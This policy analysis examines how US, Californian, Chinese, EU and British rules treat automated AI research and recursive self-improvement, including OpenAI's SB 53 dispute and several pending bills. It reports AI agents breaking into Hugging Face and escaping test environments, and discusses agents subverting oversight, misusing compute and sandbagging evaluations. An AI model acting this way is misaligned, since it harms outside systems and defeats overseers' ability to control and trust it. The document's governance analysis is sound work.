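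OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) rated the model High in cybersecurity as a precaution, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required several safeguards at this level, including protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". Within a day, the Midas Project alleged on X that OpenAI had broken SB 53 and could owe millions of dollars in fines. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the group's argument that OpenAI had released the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required.

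The disputed clause is in a table. The table's list of safeguards requires protection against misalignment without any further condition. Its explanation of the risk mentions models that could get around OpenAI's technical controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI held that the safeguards applied only to models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. Its critics thought High cyber capability was enough, and they read the phrase as only helping to explain why the safeguard exists.

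Another passage in OpenAI's framework does not clarify the clause. Under long-range autonomy, it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response whenever a model is High in any tracked category. This could mean that a High rating is enough on its own, or that the response applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that, if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified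 them before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the evidence was mixed. OpenAI conceded in the card that it had no robust tests or threshold for long-range autonomy. It also reported that the model's results in simulated cyberattacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that American government testers had seen the model make progress over tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI was monitoring the model's internal use only after the fact, and admitted that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards. In OpenAI's favour, the monitoring suggested that the model had a low tendency towards misaligned behaviour, and the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of multi-stage cyberattacks.

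The effect of the ambiguity would depend on the charge. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a court would have to decide what the clause required. The court might also have to decide whether the system card's note clarified the framework or changed it, because a developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

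The dispute had not reached that stage when Fortune reported it. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Nolan (2026) returned to the subject in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* and reported no finding by the state. The models in the break-in had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now.

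By then, people also disagreed about whether the models had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. One route to that level requires a model to find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought the models had reached that level on a plain reading, but conceded the phrase left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold but promised a technical report. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version of the framework.

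OpenAI's reading exempted it from a duty concerning large-scale internal use, which is also how labs automate their research. The dispute did not depend on whether anyone called the model a tool or a self-improving system. In the system card, OpenAI had openly considered self-improvement and ruled out a High rating, partly because of the model's results on 20 real research problems that had each delayed an OpenAI team by more than a day.

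### The same agents under both descriptions

The table shows how each trigger applies to the lab with 10,000 agents, assuming that the lab operates in California, New York and the EU and that New York's act has taken effect.

| Trigger | Developer productivity platform | System building its successor | Does the wording change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Above the American and EU thresholds | Same | No |
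| Revenue | Large developer in California and New York | Same | No |
| Release to others | No transparency report, because nobody outside has the model | Same | No |
| Internal use in California and New York | The lab must send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk | Same duty, but the lab may look harder for loss of control | Not the duty, but perhaps what the lab reports |
| Incidents in California and New York | A report only after certain harms or serious deception by the model | Same | Rarely |
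| EU rules for models used in-house | Probably outside, as an internal process | Arguably inside, as essential to a future product | Possibly |
| Intended purpose under the AI Act | High-risk if the lab also means it to evaluate staff | Not on the high-risk list | Possibly, with more duties for the platform |
| Research exemptions | Hard to claim in the EU and unavailable in New York | Easier to claim in the EU and unavailable in New York | Possibly in the EU, with fewer duties for the successor |
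| The lab's own framework | The lab may compare the agents with earlier tools | The lab may compare the agents with human researchers | Yes, if the threshold requires a judgement |
| Ban on misleading statements in California | A breach if the description materially misleads about catastrophic risk | Same test | Yes, because the statement itself can be the breach |

Changing the facts has a larger effect than changing the description. If the lab sells the model, California requires a transparency report and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply. If the lab's revenue last year was $400 million instead of $2 billion, California does not require it to publish a framework or to report on internal use. Cutting the number of agents from 10,000 to ten changes much less, because none of these laws sets a threshold for that number. Ten agents might not, however, amount to using a model "extensively".

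The lab's own framework leaves the most room for wording to affect whether a requirement applies. Suppose the framework requires stronger safeguards once AI gives each researcher the equivalent of one skilled assistant, and the lab has 1,000 researchers with ten agents each. The safeguards apply if the lab judges an agent to be worth a tenth of an assistant, but not if it judges an agent to be worth a twentieth, since each researcher then has the equivalent of only half an assistant. A team used to thinking of the agents as a platform could easily settle on the lower figure.

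Some measures of automation would depend less on how a lab describes its work. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting on how labs divide their computing power, how much of their research budget goes on capital instead of staff, how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, and how often it subverts oversight. A legal threshold based on computing power or spending would give the same result for both of the lab's documents. If a threshold were based on high-stakes decisions, the law would have to define "high-stakes", or the lab would define it.

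## Bills that name self-improvement, and the difficulty of defining it

California's SB 53 does not mention automated AI research, but several newer proposals in Congress and in California would ban, cap or monitor "self-improving" AI by name. Others would cover the same activity through general powers over frontier models. This difference matters for the escape hypothesis. Most legal duties today depend on computing power, revenue or release, so a lab gains little by calling its agents a productivity platform. Under a ban on self-improving AI, whether the lab may run the agents at all could depend on that label.

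None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which sponsors will have to reintroduce any federal bill that has not passed.

### Proposals that use the name

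Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, made the mildest request. According to LeoDex's *Senator Banks urges Trump administration to evaluate autonomous AI systems*, he wrote a letter supporting a June 2026 executive order on AI and cybersecurity, and urged federal agencies to evaluate systems that could improve themselves without human oversight. He wanted voluntary testing rather than new rules.

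In August, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill uses "self-improving" only in its title. Its operative clauses concern an AI system's ability to "autonomously facilitate or conduct research on or development of" AI.

The bill builds on agreements under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, tests frontier models before release. NIST's director could sign such an agreement only if it required the developer to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped build the model. The disclosure could include figures the developer already keeps, an estimate of how much work AI had done "without human review", and the method behind the estimate. NIST would also have to test whether the model could do AI research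 on its own. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill as H.R. 10180 and shows no progress beyond its introduction.

These conditions bind NIST's director and affect a lab only if it wants an agreement. The bill would impose no obligations on a developer that doesn't sign one, and the extra disclosure might make signing less attractive.

Representative Ro Khanna, another California Democrat, wants to go much further. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would outlaw any model that recursively self-improves, as well as any that alters its own main goals or the controls people use to contain it and shut it down. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes the plan from a summary Khanna gave CNBC in late September. The agency would license the training and deployment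 of frontier models, and independent auditors would be based in every frontier lab. Khanna said he had based the bill on talks with safety non-profits, including METR, rather than on requests from AI executives.

A summary of Khanna's plan can leave "recursively self-improve" undefined, but the final text would need a definition to be legally safe. The plan would impose criminal penalties on people who knowingly deployed an unauthorised system, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for an ordinary person to follow. An engineer would need to know, for example, whether approving a training run written mostly by AI agents was a crime.

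On 7 December, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and a state senator, Josh Becker, introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest labs could devote to recursive self-improvement (RSI). It targets the five fastest-moving labs. The Office of Emergency Services, which already receives labs' summaries of internal risk, would adjust the caps every quarter, and the labs would need independent verification of monthly safety reports. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls the plan a set of "speed limits".

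On the same day, California lawmakers introduced a package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package would also create safety standards and require plans for shutting down unsafe systems in an emergency.

### Reaching the activity through general powers

The three most developed federal proposals on frontier AI are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

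Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July. None of the 22 definitions in the July text covers self-improvement or automated research. The bill instead applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold California uses. A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how it decides whether to use a model internally.

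The July text is broader than California's law in one respect, because it lists loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident whether or not anyone is hurt, while California requires death or bodily injury. But it would let the regulator raise the computing threshold, not lower it. If better algorithms made a model below 10²⁶ operations good enough to run a lab's research, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

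Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues call the new version the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards, and note that Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor.

The MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff of California, would require companies to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. This would not by itself stop a lab from using an unreleased model to build the next one. A lab might also have less need to release its models as it got better at automating its research.

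The SAFE AI Act would close that gap. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates frontier models, could make developers set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to development. It could also require them to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and they call the Act the first bill to address recursive self-improvement directly.

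The quoted clauses of SAFE would give the government strong powers over self-improvement without using the term. The term is also absent from the announcement, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), where Jacobs cites models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act names self-improvement in its title but would mainly provide for collecting information, while Khanna's plan uses the term and includes strong powers. Whether a bill uses the term is therefore a poor guide to how strong its powers would be.

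SAFE's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. A lab advancing at twice its earlier pace, as METR estimated for Anthropic on well-specified tasks, would by then have made as much progress as it previously made in three years.

Other bills address dangerous systems in general. Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models that the government considered too dangerous. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal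 regulator was running. It defines a banned system by what it can do rather than how it was built.

### Did words or events produce the bills?

In the summer of 2026, lawmakers heard strong warnings about self-improvement and learned that AI agents had broken into outside systems. The table lists both alongside the proposals.

| 2026 | Statements and incidents | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| June | OpenAI tells lawmakers of "early signs" of RSI (2 June); Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* (4 June) | Draft that led to FRONTIER (4 June) |
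| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face; more than 1,300 AI company employees sign a statement on pacing development | FRONTIER and AI Kill Switch Acts (23 July) |
| August | Anthropic and Meta face scrutiny over break-outs by their own models | Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act |
| September | OpenAI calls for compulsory tracking of progress towards RSI (6 September) | Khanna's planned ban (28 September) |
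| November | Congressional elections | SAFE outline (19 November) |
| December | | SAFE draft, MONITOR and revised FRONTIER under discussion (4 December); California bills (7 December) |

At first sight, the timing suggests that events influenced the bills more than language did. Two leading labs were already using strong language in June, when Trahan and Obernolte published a draft that would have blocked state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The kill switch, the ban and the caps all came after the break-in.

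But a bill takes time to write, so its date of introduction is weak evidence of what prompted it. Trahan and Obernolte released their draft on the day Anthropic published its essay, so they must have written it earlier, and neither the essay nor the break-in can explain why they did. The break-in could explain why the part on frontier models became a bill only seven weeks after the draft, which the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* described as fast for Congress on any subject, but the sponsors may have already planned to introduce it then.

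The sponsors do not separate the causes in their explanations either. In *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides, they describe an AI system that escaped its test environment and compromised another company. They also present the bill as a direct response to "Pacing the Frontier", the employees' July statement, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The bill's electronic file has an earlier date, 9 July. If drafting began then, it started before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, but the date may belong only to the drafting software.

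Schiff likewise gave both reasons in September, before introducing MONITOR. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) urged colleagues to heed the warnings of experts and executives, and described developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". Common Dreams presents the Sanders and Casar bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But Sanders, quoted in the article, bases his argument on company leaders' public acknowledgment that they only partly understand the technology and are losing control of it.

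The effects of events and words are also hard to separate because lawmakers usually learn about an incident inside a lab from somebody's description of it. OpenAI called the break-in "unprecedented", and a drier account might have produced a smaller reaction. More capable agents could also have caused both the incidents and the warnings, so the two would have increased together even if only one of them influenced Congress. Public opinion may also have influenced Congress. Hashim and colleagues mention a Transformer poll in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown, and politicians faced an election in November.

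Language may have influenced the choice of remedy more than the decision to act. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, not while designing their successors. Lieu and Moran concluded from the incident that a kill switch was needed, Jacobs that outside rules were needed, and Whitesides that AI that trains AI should be monitored. Whitesides's conclusion is the furthest from what happened, and it is easier to reach if one already thinks of the labs' agents as the beginning of self-improvement. Comparing successive drafts of one bill would be a better test than the timeline, because the break-in cannot have prompted clauses on automated research that were added before the sponsors knew of it.

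### Four cases for a definition

A ban on self-improving AI has to define self-improvement carefully, because programmers already use ordinary software to improve software. For example, they often write a compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, in the language it compiles. They use the old version to build a better one, then run the new version on its own source code to produce a faster compiler. If "self-improving" meant software that contributes to its own improvement, these compilers would qualify.

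Automated hyperparameter search is harder to exclude from a definition of self-improvement. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as how strongly each error changes the model. A search program trains a model with one group of settings, measures the result, and uses it to choose the next group. It may repeat this hundreds of times with nobody watching. A coding assistant, by contrast, may write most of the code for a new model while an engineer reads and accepts each change.

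A definition might also miss a loop that it ought to catch. Agents might choose the research questions, run the experiments, prepare the data and write the training code before a manager approves the final run. That one approval would put the loop outside Anthropic's strict definition, which requires full autonomy, even if the manager understood almost nothing of what the agents did.

| Proposed test | Compiler | Hyperparameter search | Coding assistant | Loop with one approval |
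|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that "recursively self-improves" (Khanna's plan) | No | Probably not | Only on a very broad reading | Perhaps not, if approval breaks the recursion |
| AI that helps with AI development (Monitoring Act) | No, unless it contains AI | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI work "without human review" (Monitoring Act) | No, unless it contains AI | Probably yes | Not if somebody reads each change | Depends on what counts as review |
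| Too little "meaningful human oversight" (SAFE) | Unlikely | Depends on CAISI | Depends on CAISI | Yes, if CAISI requires more than a signature |
| Broadly human-level abilities (Sanders and Casar) | No | No | Only if the underlying model has them | Only if the underlying model has them |
| More than 10²⁶ training operations (FRONTIER, July text) | No | No | Yes, if the underlying model is that large | Yes, if the underlying model is that large |

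The Monitoring Act has the broadest of these tests, covering AI that merely "facilitates" research. This does little harm in a disclosure bill, since a lab could report its hyperparameter searches and continue them. The same words in Khanna's ban would outlaw tools that labs used long before ChatGPT. The ban would cover nothing that labs now do if it adopted Anthropic's narrow definition of RSI, but it would cover every frontier lab if it adopted the definition in OpenAI's June blueprint, in which AI merely accelerates AI development.

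"Without human review" is less exact than it looks, because the result depends on what is counted. Agents might make 10,000 changes to a training system, of which a manager reads 100 before approving the whole set on the basis of a summary. The lab could report that 99 per cent of the changes escaped review, or that none did because the manager approved the whole set. Under the Monitoring Act, developers would submit the method behind their estimate, so NIST could at least see which count a lab had used.

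Sanders and Casar avoid the question of who did the research, but their definition is too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. It covers systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence, and an official might decide that some existing models qualify. It could also miss a system that excelled only at AI research, unless that system could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which the definition covers separately.

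California's cap requires someone to decide which computing counts as self-improvement. A lab might use 5 per cent of its computing to run research agents, 25 per cent to run the experiments they launch, 40 per cent to train the next model and 30 per cent to serve customers. Its self-improvement share is 5 per cent if only the agents count, 30 per cent if their experiments count too, and 70 per cent if the training run is also included. A cap of 20 per cent would not affect the lab under the first definition but would force it to cut back severely under the third.

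A lab could also get round a cap on the share of computing used by its agents and their experiments, without exploiting the wording, by adding computing for other purposes. If the agents and experiments use 30 units out of 100, and the lab adds 60 units for customers, the share falls from 30 per cent to just under 19 while the research continues at the same speed. A limit on the absolute amount would prevent this, but it would restrict labs that ran larger experiments for ordinary reasons more than a cap on the share would.

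Human approval has been central to this debate since 2024, when Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that no AI should copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the criteria for meaningful approval were still unclear. SAFE would let CAISI set them. The rule could then change with the technology, but the argument about definitions would move from Congress to an agency, where labs have the most technical knowledge and a strong interest in the answer.

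The 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed about whether regulatory red lines were a good idea, but almost all favoured transparency-based measures. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies, so some of them would have seen even a well-drafted red line as a rule against something unlikely. One researcher objected that a red line could come so early that it did harm or so late that it was useless. That objection applies more to bans than to disclosure requirements.

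The preference for transparency makes sense if the boundary is unclear, because a company can report a quantity before anyone knows which value is dangerous. But Field and colleagues held their interviews almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in, and some participants may now want firmer limits. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the tools to slow development but did not say where the boundary should be.

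### Measuring automation instead

If officials cannot agree on when AI research becomes self-improving, they can try to measure how far people have handed that research over to AI. The metrics that Chan and colleagues propose would let a regulator do this without deciding whether a lab has reached RSI.

The easiest of these to calculate is the share of the research budget spent on capital instead of staff. A lab that spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on research staff has a capital share of 80 per cent. The share should rise if agents replace people. But it also rises if chips become more expensive, and a lab could lower it by paying its researchers more. An extra $1 billion in bonuses would bring this lab's share down to 73 per cent without changing who did the work. Regulators would need to know how many staff and chips a lab has, as well as how much it spends on them.

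Another of the metrics, how researchers spend their time, is closer to what the regulator wants to know. If researchers used to spend most of the week writing code and now spend it checking agents' results, their job has changed, whatever the company calls the agents. But time records are tedious to keep, and surveys depend on memory. METR has already criticised Anthropic for relying on a small staff survey with coarse questions. A lab could also record an hour of glancing at automatic summaries as an hour of supervision.

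Counts of how often AI subverts oversight create a worse incentive, because a lab can lower its count by looking less carefully. Suppose one lab monitors all its agents and finds ten incidents, while another monitors a random tenth and finds two. If their monitors are equally good, the second lab probably has about twenty incidents, but its report would look better. Such a count means little unless the lab also reports how much it monitored and how many planted test cases its monitors caught.

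The Monitoring Act has a similar loophole. It gives NIST access to metrics that a developer keeps "in the ordinary course of business", so a developer that stopped keeping an embarrassing metric would have nothing to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish such metrics voluntarily, partly because fast progress impresses people. They might keep fewer of them if a high value could lead to a cap.

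SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities would apply to results instead of labour, so a lab could not avoid them by adding more human approvals. But enforcing them would require a reliable way to measure the pace of progress. METR's reasonable estimates of the acceleration at Anthropic ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, so a legal limit of twice that pace would have fallen within the range. A lab could also choose benchmarks on which its progress looked slower, or delay the tests. It might even train a model to do poorly on them, though evaluators with access to internal results would have some chance of noticing.

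Limits on inputs are easier to check, since chips and electricity are hard to hide. But these limits miss improvements in software, which would be most of what automated researchers produce.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin and colleagues, proposes a different approach, which is to audit whether people still understand the research. Such an audit addresses the loop with one approval better than counting signatures does, because a manager who approved a training run without understanding it should fail the audit.

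How the auditor chooses the questions matters a great deal. Suppose nobody at a lab can explain 5 per cent of the changes that agents made to a model. An auditor who picked 50 changes at random would have only about an 8 per cent chance of missing all the unexplained ones (0.95⁵⁰). If nobody can explain 1 per cent, the chance rises to about 61 per cent, and one bad change may be enough to compromise a model. Passing the audit would show very little if the lab picked the changes or let staff rehearse AI-written explanations. An auditor could make rehearsal harder by asking people to predict an experiment's result before they saw it.

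Clymer and colleagues list four safeguards they consider a minimum once agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems. They should be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs. They should quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated research. They should also secure their critical software against theft.

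These safeguards concern conduct, and an inspector could test some of them directly, for example by having an agent try to start a forbidden training run. A lab could more easily get around others, by rehearsing for an inspection or by classifying a worrying new ability as less than catastrophic and so not reporting it. Somebody must also decide when agents "significantly" automate the work, which is what triggers the safeguards. That judgement is easier than deciding when AI has become recursively self-improving. By August 2026 agents at OpenAI were running for about three times as many hours as its research staff worked, which would be significant on almost any reading.

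## How governments describe automated AI research

Since Congress has not passed any of these bills, federal policy on automated AI research consists mostly of plans, executive orders and letters. If industrial language helps this research escape oversight, one would expect those documents to describe the research as productivity and then exempt it from review. Most of them barely discuss automated AI research. Governments write at length about using AI to speed up science, but very little about using it to speed up AI research. When they see a danger in frontier models, they usually describe it as a national security risk.

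An agent that proposes new alloys is doing AI for science, while one that proposes better ways to train language models is doing automated AI research. The same agent could do both, so a programme that funds AI for science may end up funding automated AI research too.

### American plans for science and industry

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), separates using AI for science from research to improve AI. The section "Invest in AI-Enabled Science" proposes automated laboratories and large public datasets, while "Advance the Science of AI" tells agencies to prioritise research into new paradigms "that advance the capabilities of AI". Only the first section notes that models show promise in forming hypotheses and designing experiments. The second does not discuss the possibility that AI might do the research.

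The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* calls the plan a "full-stack industrial and diplomatic strategy" and opens with a section on removing red tape. It praises Trump's repeal of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had required developers to report to the government on the training and safety testing of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The requirement depended on computing power, not on how developers described their work, and it ended because a new president opposed it.

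The plan includes some safety work. It says the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and proposes a defence research programme on interpreting and controlling them, mainly so that the armed forces can rely on AI. It also asks CAISI, the federal centre that tests frontier models, to work with developers to evaluate these models for risks such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. None of this work would obviously cover a model that doubled the speed of a lab's research.

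At least one contributor to the plan later took self-improvement seriously. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan as a White House official, published his essays on the subject seven months after it appeared. The essays don't show that he held the same views in 2025, or that anyone kept those views out of the plan.

The U.S. government uses industrial language more heavily to describe the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Department of Energy. Trump's November 2025 order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), compares the programme to the Manhattan Project and promises AI agents that will "automate research workflows". The department's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets the goal of doubling the "productivity and impact" of American research. An official said "AI is a tool", according to a report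 on the mission by the American Institute of Physics.

The order also calls for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization", which could cover automated AI research, but the programme's projects are narrower. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* lists 26 challenges, including fusion energy, nuclear clean-up and water forecasting, and none is about improving AI models. In July 2026, the White House announced more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, which it called a mission "on AI for Science".

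Several challenges could still improve AI indirectly. One would use AI to design more efficient chips, including chips for AI. Another concerns data centres, and a third aims to at least halve the time it takes to deploy nuclear reactors, partly because data centres need the power. AI would then help produce the hardware and electricity it runs on, though chip factories and reactors take years to build. IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* says that many challenges will also need purpose-built models. An agent that helped a national laboratory train such a model would be doing automated AI research in the broad sense.

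The order sets rules for classification, cybersecurity and vetting users, but it does not create a safety review for agents. The energy secretary must report every year on the platform's capabilities, users, results and partnerships, but not on whether the agents did what people intended. That could matter because the U.S. Department of Energy already describes one group of agents, URSA, as forming "an autonomous research workflow" that can take a broad scientific objective through several stages of investigation. Researchers have used URSA to discover materials and design fusion fuel capsules. If they used it to improve AI models, the order would not require any further check.

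This is weak evidence that the programme avoids oversight. The United States had no general safety review of AI research when the mission began, so there was none to avoid, and calling URSA a self-improving system would not have created one.

### The June order on AI and cybersecurity

Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June, the same day OpenAI told lawmakers about early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The order does not mention self-improvement. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

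Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. A model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking would not be covered. If a lab used a covered model internally for six months before sharing it with partners, and gave the government the full 30 days, the model could already have done about five months of research before officials saw it. A lab may ask for an assessment while a model is under development, but it doesn't have to.

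Trump had planned to sign a broader order in May. According to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026), he postponed the ceremony, reportedly after prominent technology executives objected, and told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects of it". This fits the view that interests affect regulation more than vocabulary does.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents or who had seen it. The White House still had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers more than cyber capability.

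### Chinese, European and British texts

China's "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, also uses industrial language. It promises a revolutionary leap in "productive forces", a Marxist term for the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society produces things. Like the American plan, it covers AI that speeds up scientific discovery separately from research on AI itself, which includes finding more efficient ways to train models. The policy doesn't treat the use of AI to improve AI as a separate risk.

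China's main binding rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They explicitly exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A Chinese lab that ran 10,000 agents on its own research would be outside these rules whether it called the agents a platform or a successor-building system. The exclusion predates the AI Plus policy by two years, so that policy's language cannot explain it.

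Other Chinese rules do apply to research before release. Regulations on research ethics, in force since December 2023, require an extra expert review for some projects, including those developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. A lab could argue that agents writing training code do not fit that category, so how it describes them might affect whether the project gets the extra review.

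China's AI Safety Governance Framework comes much closer to describing self-improving AI. The 2024 version, from a national standards committee, warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. But the framework is guidance and carries no penalties, and the 2023 measures exclude the internal work where this danger might arise.

The European Commission makes the clearest distinction between using AI in science and doing research to improve AI. RAISE, its programme for AI and science, launched in 2025 with two parts, "AI in Science" and "Science for AI". The second explicitly covers research to advance frontier AI, especially safe and secure AI. Any binding review would come from the AI Act, which has exclusions for research and may not cover models used only internally.

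In Britain, the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mostly about growth and productivity. A month later, ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and emphasised weapons, cyberattacks and crime. But the institute kept studying loss of control over AI, and that summer it announced a fund for alignment research. It tested companies' models by agreement and had no legal power to demand access, before or after the name change.

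| Programme or rule | Words used | Is improving AI in scope? | Safety review |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Action Plan | Innovation, leadership, red tape | Yes, as research for agencies to fund | Evaluations with developers, mainly for cyber and weapons risks |
| Genesis Mission | Productivity, acceleration, national effort | Indirectly, through chips, power and purpose-built models | None in the order beyond security and vetting rules |
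| June 2026 American order | Innovation and security | Not addressed | Voluntary, based on cyber capability |
| China's AI Plus | Productive forces | Yes, including better training methods | Depends on separate rules |
| China's 2023 measures | Services to the public | Only if it leads to a public service | Security assessment for some public services |
| EU's RAISE | Science for AI, AI in science | Yes | The AI Act, where it applies |
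| British action plan | Growth and productivity | Partly, through support for AI companies | Institute's tests, by agreement |

### The scientists' red line

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed a rule against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. They stated that "improve" included creating new systems of similar or greater ability. The rule would apply regardless of the terms a programme used to describe its work.

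The rule would cover a lab's agents when they build the next model, even if the lab calls them a productivity tool. But it would permit the work if people approved it and assisted with it. The rule was a statement by individuals, so it did not bind any government.

Two months later, the ministerial statement from the AI summit in Seoul used similar language. The signatories, including the United States and Britain, recognised severe risks from models that could replicate and adapt autonomously "without explicit human approval or permission". China did not sign. The ministers were not formally replying to the scientists, and they identified a risk without prohibiting anything. Their term "adaptation" also refers less clearly to building a more capable successor than the scientists' wording does.

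The Trump administration has since turned away from international rules. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes the American delegation's message in February as "the rejection of global governance". This general position makes American support for an international red line unlikely, but it is not a response to the Beijing proposal.

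### The order against Anthropic's models

In its strongest action against a frontier model in 2026, the US government used the language of national security. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order came eight days after Anthropic published its essay on self-improvement and three days after it released Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

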